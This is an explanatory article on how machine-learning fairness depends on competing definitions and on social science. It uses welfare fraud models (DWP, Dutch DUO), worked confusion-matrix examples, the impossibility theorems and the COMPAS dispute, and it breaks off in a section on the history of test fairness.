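# How far reducing bias in machine learning depends on fairness definitions and on social science

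## What is bias in a machine learning system, and where can it be reduced?

In machine learning, a program derives its own rule for making predictions from past examples. Lenders use these predictions when deciding on loans, employers when screening applicants, courts when deciding whom to hold before trial, and governments when choosing whose claims to check. People who call such a system biased usually mean that its results are unjustifiably worse for some groups than for others. Reducing this bias is partly a job for computer scientists, who have tried to define equal treatment precisely enough to use in calculations. It also requires understanding what the data represent in people's lives, and economists, psychologists, sociologists and lawyers have more experience with that.

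### A model that flags benefit applications

Suppose a welfare agency receives far more applications than its staff can check, so it trains a model on its records of past applications, the *training data*. Each record contains *features*, facts available when the application came in, such as the applicant's age, household and type of work. Each also contains a *target label*, the recorded quantity that developers train the model to predict. Here the label is whether an official who looked at the application refused to pay. Training searches for the combination of features that best predicts the label. For a new application, the trained model returns a *risk score*, say 0.3, which estimates the probability of a refusal. The agency picks a *threshold* and sends every application that scores above it to an inspector.

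Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system much like this. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, wait some weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance. DWP's official record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a model that learns from claim characteristics and past outcomes to estimate the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee reviews requests with high scores and decides whether to pay. The department states in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It may soon use such models more widely. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that the department is testing one that picks Universal Credit claims for review.

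An agency wants to know whether an applicant is trying to get money they have no right to. This is the *construct*, and the label only approximates it. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same British model, counts a flag as correct when an employee refused payment, even if the refusal was a mistake. Whether a wrong payment counts as fraud also depends on what an official believes about the claimant's intent. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), the public auditor's yearly report on the department, DWP classes a claimant's inaccurate statement as fraud if it suspects intent and as claimant error if it does not.

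Now take 1,000 new applications and assume, for the moment, that someone knows the truth about all of them. In 100 cases the money is not due. The *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome in question, is then 10%. The model flags 150 applications, with these (invented) results:

| | Money not due | Money due |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 true positives | 90 false positives |
| Not flagged | 40 false negatives | 810 true negatives |

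This table is the *confusion matrix*. "Positive" means that the model raised a flag, which is bad for the applicant. The true positive rate is the share of undue applications that the model flags, 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of proper applications that it flags, 90 out of 900, or 10%. Of the 150 flags, 60 are correct, or 40%. Much of the argument about fairness is about which of these rates should be equal between groups. Moving the threshold changes all three rates at once. If the agency lowered it until 300 applications went to inspectors, it might catch 80 undue applications instead of 60, but it would also check 220 people with proper claims instead of 90.

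A real agency can usually fill in only the top row, because nobody examines the applications that the model let through to learn which were wrong. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe the same gap, known as selective labels, in lending, where a bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid. DWP does send a random sample of low-scoring requests to its staff, partly to look for false negatives. But in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, the department's most senior civil servant, Schofield (2025), concedes that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries and cannot give the exact proportion of advance requests that are fraudulent. Its estimate for 2024–25 runs from £0 to £60 million, so the base rate is itself uncertain.

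### Statistical bias, disparity and unfairness

*Bias in AI systems* (Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour, 2026) defines a system as biased if any widely accepted fairness metric, which measures a gap between groups, differs from zero. This rule is easy to apply, but almost every system would count as biased under it, and it uses the same label for problems that need different remedies.

Mitchell and colleagues define *statistical bias* as a systematic mismatch between the training sample and the world as it currently is. If inspectors spent years concentrating on one district, the records will show more refusals there whether or not its residents behave differently. A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups in decisions or errors, whatever its cause. *Unfairness* is a judgement that the treatment wrongs somebody, and it cannot be calculated without a moral or legal premise. Better data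 do not settle whether the treatment is unfair either, because accurate records can describe objectionable social arrangements, a problem Mitchell and colleagues call *societal bias*.

A disparity between groups can exist without being unfair. Suppose that self-employed applicants misstate their income more often, only because it changes from month to month, and that more men than women are self-employed. The model flags 20% of men and 10% of women, a disparity of two to one, and 40% of the flags in each group prove correct. If the check takes an hour and costs the applicant nothing, it is hard to see how the disparity is unfair to anyone.

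DWP found that between April 2024 and March 2025 its model flagged non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and officials upheld the flags about equally often (the ratio was 0.97, statistically indistinguishable from 1). The model flagged applicants aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate of those aged 35 to 44, but officials upheld the flags for the older group only 0.58 times as often. The figures for older applicants look like a plain defect, and the department accepts that the model is not working as well as expected for them. The nationality figures are harder to interpret. They are acceptable if fairness only requires flags to be correct equally often for each group. But if non-UK nationals are flagged more than twice as often and the flags are equally often correct, they also receive more than twice as many mistaken flags per applicant, which is a problem for anyone concerned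 about applicants with a proper claim. The 0.97 ratio also depends on the officials' own decisions, and it could be the result of officials being quicker to doubt foreign applicants. DWP cites the results for both groups as reasons to retrain the model, but concludes that there are "minimal concerns" of discrimination.

A system can also be unfair when its results show no disparity between groups. Since 2018–19 the head of the National Audit Office has objected that DWP classes some misdeclared income from other benefits as claimant error, although the department's own records show what those benefits are. If a model learned from such labels, it could flag men and women, young and old, at identical rates, and applicants could still be blamed for misdeclaring income that the department already had on record. Equal rates can also hide unequal harm, since a late payment does more damage to a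 person with no savings. Mitchell and colleagues point out that standard evaluations count an error as equally harmful to everyone it affects.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Fairness through unawareness means withholding the *protected attribute* from a model to reduce bias. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law restricts unequal treatment or which makes such treatment morally suspect. In the example of the self-employed, withholding sex would change nothing, because the model could use self-employment instead. Self-employment is a *proxy* for sex here, meaning a variable that carries information about a protected attribute without naming it.

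Very simple systems can have this problem. From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch agency for student finance, DUO, used a fixed rule, not machine learning, to score students for the risk that they were drawing a grant improperly. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) lists the rule's three inputs as type of education, age and distance from the parental address. Vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents scored higher. The rule did not use students' origin, but it was twice as likely to label students with a non-European migration background "high risk" as students of Dutch descent, because students with that background tend to live closer to their parents, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). DUO scored over 350,000 students, and the unequal treatment went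 unnoticed for more than ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

The British nationality gap may well have a similar structure. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), by the IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, reports DWP's assurances that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. If so, the difference in flags must come from other features on which the two groups differ. Outsiders cannot tell which ones because the details are classified.

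Developers could try deleting the proxies too. Some are easy to spot, but others exist only as combinations of features. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a résumé as an example of a single revealing feature, and a person's browsing history as an example of many features that together reveal sex. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that it is unclear how best to measure the link between a feature and a protected attribute. One approach is to delete what the rules require and then try to predict the attribute from the rest. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) does this with police narratives, comparing how well race can be predicted from the full text and from the text without explicit mentions of race, skin tone and names, which California's rules for race-blind charging require to be removed.

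Deleting variables also has drawbacks. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who observe that withholding such variables often removes criteria that are justifiably relevant to the decision. In the example, self-employment is a proxy for sex, but it is also the reason the declared income is wrong. An agency that holds no data on a protected attribute also cannot detect its own disparities on it. Too few flagged claimants had answered DWP's optional equality questions, so the department could check for disparities by age but not by ethnicity or any other protected attribute.

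### Where a developer can act

The earliest choices are what the agency wants to achieve, whom the model will score, which label it will predict and what will happen to those it flags. They are easy to overlook because fairness metrics take them as given. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of courts that predict who will fail to appear for trial. A court that considers only release, bail or detention leaves out text-message reminders and help with transport. A benefits agency has similar options. Misreported income from other benefits cost DWP an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 across the benefits it measured, and the National Audit Office thinks that better use of the department's own data, which would flag nobody, could reduce such overpayments significantly. The choice of label matters just as much, as American hospitals found with a program that predicted patients' health care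 costs when the aim was to find the patients in greatest need.

Bias can also be reduced during data collection, but collecting more data doesn't always help. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the example of two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women and the detector improves, because its training data had included too few. Her colleague has a model that rates female job candidates poorly. He also collects more records of women, but the model doesn't improve, because it was trained on human ratings used as a proxy for qualification, and the new ratings from the same source have the same fault. The disparity alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

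During training, developers choose the type of model and what it should optimise, which is usually accuracy across all groups combined. Afterwards they set the threshold, which determines the trade-off between missed cases and needless checks. *Mitigation methods* are procedures that reduce a chosen disparity. Some change the data before training, for instance by giving certain records more weight. Others add a fairness condition to the goal of accuracy during training. A third kind leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the decisions, for instance by using different thresholds for different groups. None of these methods tests whether the label was the right one or whether an inspection was the right response.

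Deployment involves people whom the developers do not control. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms with the participation of those concerned, warns that systems introduced to aid human judgement can gradually move towards making decisions on their own. DWP tries to prevent this by mixing random cases with the flagged ones and not telling staff which are which. Monitoring has to continue for as long as the system runs, because applicants and methods of cheating change.

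### Four things that social science can supply

*Theory of measurement* is the study of whether a recorded number measures the construct it is meant to measure, and whether it does so equally well in every group. Psychologists who study testing have worked on this since the 1960s, when they began to examine how fairly educational tests predict later performance. To apply it to benefits, researchers would give the same files to several officials and check whether the officials agree, and whether they agree less about some kinds of applicant.

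*Knowledge of the domain* covers how people live and how institutions produce records. Anyone familiar with how Dutch students live could have warned DUO about distance from the parental home. Mitchell and colleagues mention that credit records count only loans from formal institutions, and so understate the reliability of immigrant communities whose members have historically lent to each other. Statistical tests on the credit records alone would not reveal this.

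Other questions have no answer that an expert could look up, so they require *consultation of affected people*. One example is whether an image search for "CEO" should show 5% women because women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018. Suresh and Guttag hold that a variety of stakeholders, including the people affected, should weigh the harm and decide, even if their decision conflicts with accurate data. Benefit applicants, for example, know what burden an inspection places on them, which the confusion matrix does not show.

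*Field evaluation* is the study of what a system does once it is in use, compared with what would have happened otherwise. A smaller gap on test data may not last when the system meets new applicants and real inspectors, and even a smaller gap in use may leave nobody better off. DWP has some evidence of this kind. Its model finds fraudulent requests about three times as effectively as random selection, and claimants it flagged but staff then approved waited a median of one day longer for their money. Over three years staff refused about 7,000 flagged requests, which according to Schofield saved less than £5 million directly. These figures do not show how many of the people refused were entitled to the advance, or how they managed without it.

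## What does each fairness definition require, and which can hold together?

DWP's model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but its flags were correct about equally often for both groups. A *fairness definition* is a condition that a system must meet to count as fair, and the choice of definition determines which of these results matters. Researchers have proposed dozens of definitions. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into those based on a system's output and those based on its errors. Several of them cannot hold at the same time, and a single example can show why.

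Suppose the welfare agency's model scores 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. The money is not due in 50 of the first and 20 of the second (unrealistically high base rates, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple). In both groups the model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Money not due, flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Money not due, not flagged | 10 | 4 |
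| Money due, flagged | 10 | 16 |
| Money due, not flagged | 40 | 64 |

In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that the money is not due, F = 1 means that the model flags the application, and G is the applicant's group. P(F = 1 | G = A) is the probability of a flag given that the applicant is in group A.

### Definitions that compare groups

*Statistical parity*, also called demographic parity, requires the model to flag both groups at the same rate:

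P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B)

The model flags 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so it fails statistical parity, which requires equal rates. An agency can run this test without knowing which claims were proper. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, links this advantage to the test's adoption in many legal and professional frameworks.

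A perfect model would also fail statistical parity here. If it flagged exactly the 50 undue applications in group A and the 20 in group B, it would make no mistakes, but its flag rates would still be 50% and 20%. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) adds that an inaccurate model can pass. A lender could pick good borrowers in one group and choose almost at random in the other, and still satisfy statistical parity by accepting the same percentage of each. The paper notes that this can happen without bad intent when there is little training data on one group.

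Their alternative is *equalized odds*, which compares people who have the same outcome:

P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

This definition requires the true positive rate and the false positive rate to each be the same in both groups. The model in the example passes, and a perfect model always would. A model that flagged everybody, nobody, or people by coin toss would also pass, so passing is not evidence that a model is good. The test also requires the true outcomes for people the model did not flag, which DWP mostly lacks.

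*Equal opportunity* keeps the half of equalized odds that concerns true positives:

P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Hardt and colleagues designed equal opportunity with decisions in mind where Y = 1 is the good outcome, such as repaying a loan. People who would repay then have the same chance of getting the loan, whatever their group. In a fraud model, Y = 1 is the bad outcome, and the same formula only equalises fraudsters' chance of getting caught across groups. Protecting applicants with legitimate claims requires equal false positive rates. It is therefore worth checking which outcome an audit codes as 1 before interpreting a pass on equal opportunity.

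*Predictive parity* starts from the flag and looks at how often it is right:

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = B)

This share is the *positive predictive value*, or PPV. It is 40 out of 50 in group A, or 80%, and 16 out of 32 in group B, or 50%. The model therefore fails this definition, and an inspector who learned of the gap would have good reason to take flags in group B less seriously.

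*Calibration within groups* applies to the risk score S, before anyone sets a threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, require that a score mean what it appears to mean in each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

Calibration requires that, among applicants with a score of 0.3, the money is not due in 30% of cases, in both group A and group B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version, in which a given score only has to correspond to the same rate in both groups, even if that rate differs from the score. Calibration alone guarantees very little. If the money were not due in 50% of cases in group A and 20% in group B, a model that gave everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2 would be perfectly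 calibrated, but it would treat each applicant as the average member of their group.

A calibrated score also doesn't guarantee predictive parity, as Chouldechova points out, because scores above the threshold can have a different distribution in each group. Suppose the agency flags everyone who scores above 0.5. In group A, it flags 30 people with a score of 0.9 and 10 with 0.6. In group B, it flags 10 people with 0.9 and 30 with 0.6. Each score corresponds to the same probability in both groups, but about 83% of the flags are correct in A and about 68% in B. By contrast, if a score satisfies equalized odds, so do the decisions made with any threshold on it.

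### Definitions that concern one person

A model can match all the averages and still treat two nearly identical applicants very differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed *individual fairness*, the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. For any two people x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) gives the probability of each possible decision about x, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no flag, D can be the difference between the two people's chances of being flagged. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances can differ by at most ten percentage points. A fixed threshold usually breaks this condition. With a cut-off of 0.3, an applicant at 0.29 will not be inspected, while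 one at 0.31 certainly will. To comply, the agency would have to randomize some decisions near the cut-off.

Individual fairness depends almost entirely on the distance d, and Dwork and colleagues describe justifying access to d as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagine that a regulator would set it or a civil rights organisation would propose it, in public and open to revision. Suppose the distance is 0 between two claims that are both proper or both improper, and 1 otherwise. Then all proper claims must have the same chance of being flagged, whichever group they come from, and so must all improper claims, so individual fairness implies equalized odds. If the distance between any two claims is 0, it implies statistical parity instead. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees similar flag rates across groups only if the groups are already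 close under the chosen distance. Individual fairness therefore leaves the disagreement about group definitions unsettled and moves it to the choice of d.

*Counterfactual fairness* asks what would have happened to the same person in a different group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it like this for an applicant from group A with features x:

P(F(G←A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(F(G←B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

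F(G←B) is the decision this applicant would get if they belonged to group B and everything that group membership affects had changed accordingly. Calculating it requires a causal model, a set of equations that state which variables influence which. The developer infers the applicant's background factors from what is known about them, changes the group in the equations, then recomputes the features and the prediction. Changing only the group in the data would miss its effects on other features. In the Dutch student grants case, for example, a student of different descent might also have lived further from their parents.

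Their car insurance example shows how this can reverse the usual advice to leave out protected attributes. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anyone else. If the insurer sets prices by car colour alone, it overcharges that group even though it never uses race. If it uses both colour and race, the prices are counterfactually fair (at least in a linear model), because knowing race lets the insurer correct for the part of the preference that is unrelated to aggression.

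Nobody can tell from a table of flags and outcomes whether a model meets this definition. Hardt and colleagues show that different causal structures can produce the same statistics for group, outcome and prediction, even when intuition would call one fair and the other not. The causal model therefore has to come from outside those statistics, and experts may disagree about it. The definition may also differ little from statistical parity in practice. The simplest way to satisfy it is to use only variables that group membership does not cause. If those variables have the same distribution in both groups, the predictions do too, and the model meets statistical parity. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) makes this connection in its title, using another name for statistical parity.

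### Why equal error rates and equally reliable flags conflict

In the example, equalized odds holds and predictive parity fails. To see why, let p be a group's base rate and N its size. The model correctly flags TPR × p × N people, where TPR is the true positive rate, and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N, where FPR is the false positive rate. The ratio of wrong to correct flags is also (1 − PPV)/PPV, by the definition of PPV. Hence

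(1 − PPV)/PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p]

and, solving for the false positive rate,

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A and 0.25 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group B. Raising group B's PPV to 80% at the same true positive rate requires lowering its false positive rate to 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, or 4 false flags instead of 16.

Chouldechova concludes from this identity that two groups with the same PPV but different base rates cannot have both the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, because the first factor on the right differs. The identity holds for any yes-or-no decision, so a better algorithm doesn't remove the conflict unless it produces no false positives. In that case, PPV is 1 and the right-hand side is zero for both groups.

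The agency can't simply choose a false positive rate of 5% for group B, either, because a stricter threshold would lose true positives along with false ones. To remove 12 false flags and keep all 16 correct ones, it needs a model that distinguishes better between applicants in group B. With such a model, equalized odds would fail. The agency could restore it by flagging 12 more proper claims in group B at random, but this would help nobody in group A. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where constraints meant to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

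Other combinations are possible even with these unequal base rates. Each row of the table below is a different set of flags for the same 200 people, with the figures for group A first:

| Flags (correct) in A and B | TPR | FPR | PPV | Definitions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (40) and 32 (16) | 80%, 80% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 50% | Equalized odds, equal opportunity |
| 50 (40) and 20 (16) | 80%, 80% | 20%, 5% | 80%, 80% | Equal opportunity, predictive parity |
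| 50 (40) and 50 (16) | 80%, 80% | 20%, 42.5% | 80%, 32% | Equal opportunity, statistical parity |
| 20 (16) and 20 (16) | 32%, 80% | 8%, 5% | 80%, 80% | Statistical parity, predictive parity |

When two groups have different base rates, equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) is compatible with equal flag rates or equal PPV, but not with both. The flag rate times the PPV always equals the base rate times the true positive rate, so if the groups have the same flag rate and PPV, their true positive rates must differ.

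No row has both statistical parity and equalized odds. When the groups have equal error rates, the gap in flag rates is the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR), here 0.3 × 0.6, or 18 percentage points. It vanishes only if the base rates are equal or the flags are no better than chance. Bargh analyses this case and advises examining the base rates before enforcing statistical parity. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a version of this result for features. When base rates differ, a developer who removes all information about the group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, also removes everything that helps predict the outcome. The paper studies every finite checklist of fairness criteria and recovers the familiar conflicts as the checklist grows.

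### The theorem about scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for risk scores, without a threshold. It concerns calibration within groups and two kinds of balance, which are versions of equal error rates for scores. The average score of people who have the outcome must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not.

The proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome, because each score is the right proportion for those who receive it. In the example they add up to 50 in group A and 20 in group B. Let y be the average score of people whose money is not due and x the average score of everyone else. Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups, so

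Group A: 50x + 50y = 50

Group B: 80x + 20y = 20

The first equation gives x = 1 − y and the second gives x = (1 − y)/4. Both hold only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates had been equal, the two equations would have been the same, and giving everyone the base rate as their score would have satisfied all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues show that all three conditions can hold together only when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. This is true whether software or a human official assigns the scores.

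The second row of the table above shows how large the imbalance can be. The agency could attach calibrated scores to those decisions, with 0.8 for everyone flagged, 0.2 for the others in group A and 0.05 for the others in group B. People with a proper claim would then have an average score of 0.32 in group A and about 0.09 in group B, so they would look more than three times as suspicious in group A even though the scores are calibrated. Calibration also rules out statistical parity in the sense of equal average scores, because each group's average score is its base rate.

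### COMPAS

A dispute about American courts made this conflict public in 2016. The company Northpointe sold a tool named COMPAS that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more, "medium" or "high", as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its results for 6,150 black and white defendants were:

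| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score, and white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have a low score. Northpointe replied that ProPublica had neglected the base rates and that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Another group of researchers found that it was calibrated. ProPublica was relying on equalized odds and Northpointe on predictive parity, and the figures support each side under its own definition.

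Chouldechova showed that with these base rates, a score that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. Across all defendants, COMPAS flagged 63% of reoffenders, and 61% of its flags were correct. If both figures had held for each group, the identity gives false positive rates of about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, so most of the 21-point gap would remain. But the false positive rates could also have been equal at equal PPV, if COMPAS had flagged about 1.6 times as large a share of white reoffenders as of black ones.

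Northpointe objected that counting "medium" scores as flags inflated the false positive rate. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that the disparity grew to three to one when only "high" scores counted, so the choice of cut-off did not create it. ProPublica also calculated likelihood ratios (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate) of 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. It wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. In its own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds of reoffending, and black defendants in these data had higher odds to begin with.

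Neither side's definition measures how much the errors harm defendants. Chouldechova calculates the harm for a simple hypothetical policy that gives everyone above the cut-off a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the expected difference in sentence between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If a higher-risk score added twelve months, black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts.

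COMPAS did worse on predictive parity between the sexes. Of the women rated high-risk, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men with the same rating. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. A claim that a tool is "fair by predictive parity" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the groups being compared.

The figures also depend on ProPublica's data. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) reports an important mistake in the datasets ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. Many later papers tested their methods on the same data. The arithmetic of the conflict doesn't depend on these numbers, but anyone who quotes them as facts about Broward County should be careful, especially with the base rates.

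### How much room the theorems leave

The theorems concern exact equality, which hardly anyone demands in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions almost hold, then prediction must be almost perfect or the base rates almost equal. "Almost" means that the permitted departure from perfect prediction or equal base rates shrinks to zero as the tolerance for violating the conditions does. Someone who would accept a gap of five percentage points would find it more useful to know how large a departure that gap allows.

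Bell and colleagues put false positive rates, false negative rates and PPVs on a grid in steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfy the identity in both groups. When each metric had to be equal across groups, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. When each metric could differ by up to ten points, they found 199,314. These totals depend on the grid, but the comparison is still informative. When each metric could differ by up to five points, they found many combinations as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and more of them when the predictions were more accurate.

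COMPAS falls within that range, with base rates 12 points apart. If flags were correct for 64% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants, and the true positive rates were 50% and 55%, the false positive rates would be about 30% and 25%. All three measures would then differ by about five points between the groups, compared with about 20 points for both kinds of error in ProPublica's figures. In the invented example, the agency could not keep all three differences within five points without changing group A's rates, because group B's false positive rate would need to be at least 15% but could be at most about 7%.

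To test the idea on real data, Bell and colleagues had an optimisation program look for a set of people to select that met all the conditions at once, with 30% of the selections wrong. Some of their results:

| Prediction task | Base rates | Share of people selected for which a solution exists |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, New York | Women 44.3%, men 48.7% | Any |
| Mathematics exam, Ukraine | Rural 39.9%, urban 28.1% | 5% to 90% |
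| Diabetes risk, Bangladesh | Women 90.1%, men 44.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Ukrainian language exam | Women 4.3%, men 10.7% | None |

The last row looks odd because its gap of 6.4 points is one of the smaller ones. The identity uses the odds of the outcome, p/(1 − p), and in the language exam the odds for men are about 2.7 times those for women. For employment the ratio is only 1.2. When an outcome is rare, as fraud usually is, a small gap in percentage points can therefore still be a large difference in odds. The diabetes result is less encouraging than it seems. If a clinic selects very few people from a population where most have the outcome, the true and false positive rates are both close to zero, so they can't differ by much.

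This work has two limitations. First, the program knew everyone's outcome when it made its selection, so the experiment shows that a fair selection exists, not that a model trained on past data would find it. Second, a tolerance in percentage points can allow large relative differences when errors are rare. False positive rates of 1% and 6% fall within a five-point tolerance, but people in the second group face six times the risk of a mistaken flag. Bell and colleagues also show that dividing groups more finely, for instance by race and sex together, never reduces the largest gap in base rates and usually increases it, which leaves fewer solutions.

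Applying the definitions at different stages can also ease the conflict. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) cites earlier work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showing that scores can sometimes be calibrated while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. This helps a person who sees the score, but not an inspector who sees only the flag, because flags in the group with the lower base rate will still be wrong more often.

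### Making the base rates equal

The conflict disappears when base rates are equal, so one can also try to make them equal. Kusner and colleagues would do this by changing what the model predicts. They argue that default is the wrong basis for a lending decision if group membership causes people to default more often, for example because employers discriminate against them. The model should instead predict the part of the outcome that group membership did not cause. That part is independent of the group by construction, so the conflict between equal opportunity and predictive parity no longer matters. However, the lender still bears the losses from actual defaults, and the approach depends on the accuracy of the causal model.

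Penn and Patty keep the outcome and change people's behaviour. In their model each person chooses whether to comply with a rule, such as reporting income truthfully. Complying has a private cost c, and a favourable decision is worth r more than an unfavourable one. They call r the *stakes*. Here a "positive" is a favourable decision, so the true positive rate is the chance that a person who complies receives one, and the false positive rate is the same chance for a person who does not. Compliance therefore pays if

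c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

A group's base rate is the share of its members who comply, which now depends on r. The designer first equalises the error rates, which may require making some decisions at random, and then sets r separately for each group so that the same share of each complies. With equal base rates and equal error rates, the groups have identical confusion matrices, so equalized odds and predictive parity both hold. Penn and Patty prove that under mild conditions this is always possible for two groups, without discouraging compliance in either.

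In their first example, the cost of compliance is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups and a mean of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Without any incentive, 50% of the first group and 16% of the second comply. The designer leaves the stakes for the first group at zero and raises them for the second until 50% of that group complies. With the true and false positive rates used above, 80% and 20%, the PPV in the second group rises from about 43% to 80%, matching the first. The designer could also set positive stakes for the first group, but those for the second would always have to be higher.

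Identical decisions then have different consequences depending on a person's group. Since r is only the difference between a favourable and an unfavourable decision, the stronger incentive could be either a larger benefit or a heavier fine for the group that already finds it harder to comply. Penn and Patty show that this inequality is unavoidable when one group's costs are higher across the whole distribution. In other cases, equal stakes can work. In one of their examples, the same strong incentive raises compliance to 84% in both groups. In another, equal stakes equalise base rates only by rewarding people who break the rule, and compliance falls to 16% in both groups.

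The result is consistent with the earlier theorems because it uses one of their exceptions. It also requires the designer to know how costly compliance is for people in each group, and people must understand the incentives and respond to them. The authors think their model suits tax compliance and eligibility for benefits. They exclude medical diagnoses and past criminal history, which incentives can't change.

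## Can argument settle which definition is right?

The theorems show that a developer usually has to give up some fairness definitions, but they don't show which ones. Psychologists faced the same choice half a century ago. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination in employment and federally funded education, critics soon asked whether admission and hiring tests discriminated against black candidates. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the attempts that followed to define a fair test.

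### The dispute over fair tests

T. Anne Cleary, who worked for a large American testing company, gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in the 1960s. Under her definition, a test is biased if one line, fitted to all students together to predict college grades from test scores, consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for a particular group. Cleary compared SAT scores with grades at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted better grades for black students than they went on to earn, which under her definition is a bias in their favour.

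Cleary's critics objected that she ignored how false positives and false negatives differ between groups with different base rates. One of them, Thorndike, proposed in 1971 that the number of people selected, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same in every group. This ratio equals the true positive rate divided by the positive predictive value. In the welfare example, group A has 50 undue applications and the model flags 50, while group B has 20 and the model flags 32. The ratios are 1 and 1.6, so the model fails Thorndike's test even though it satisfies equalized odds.

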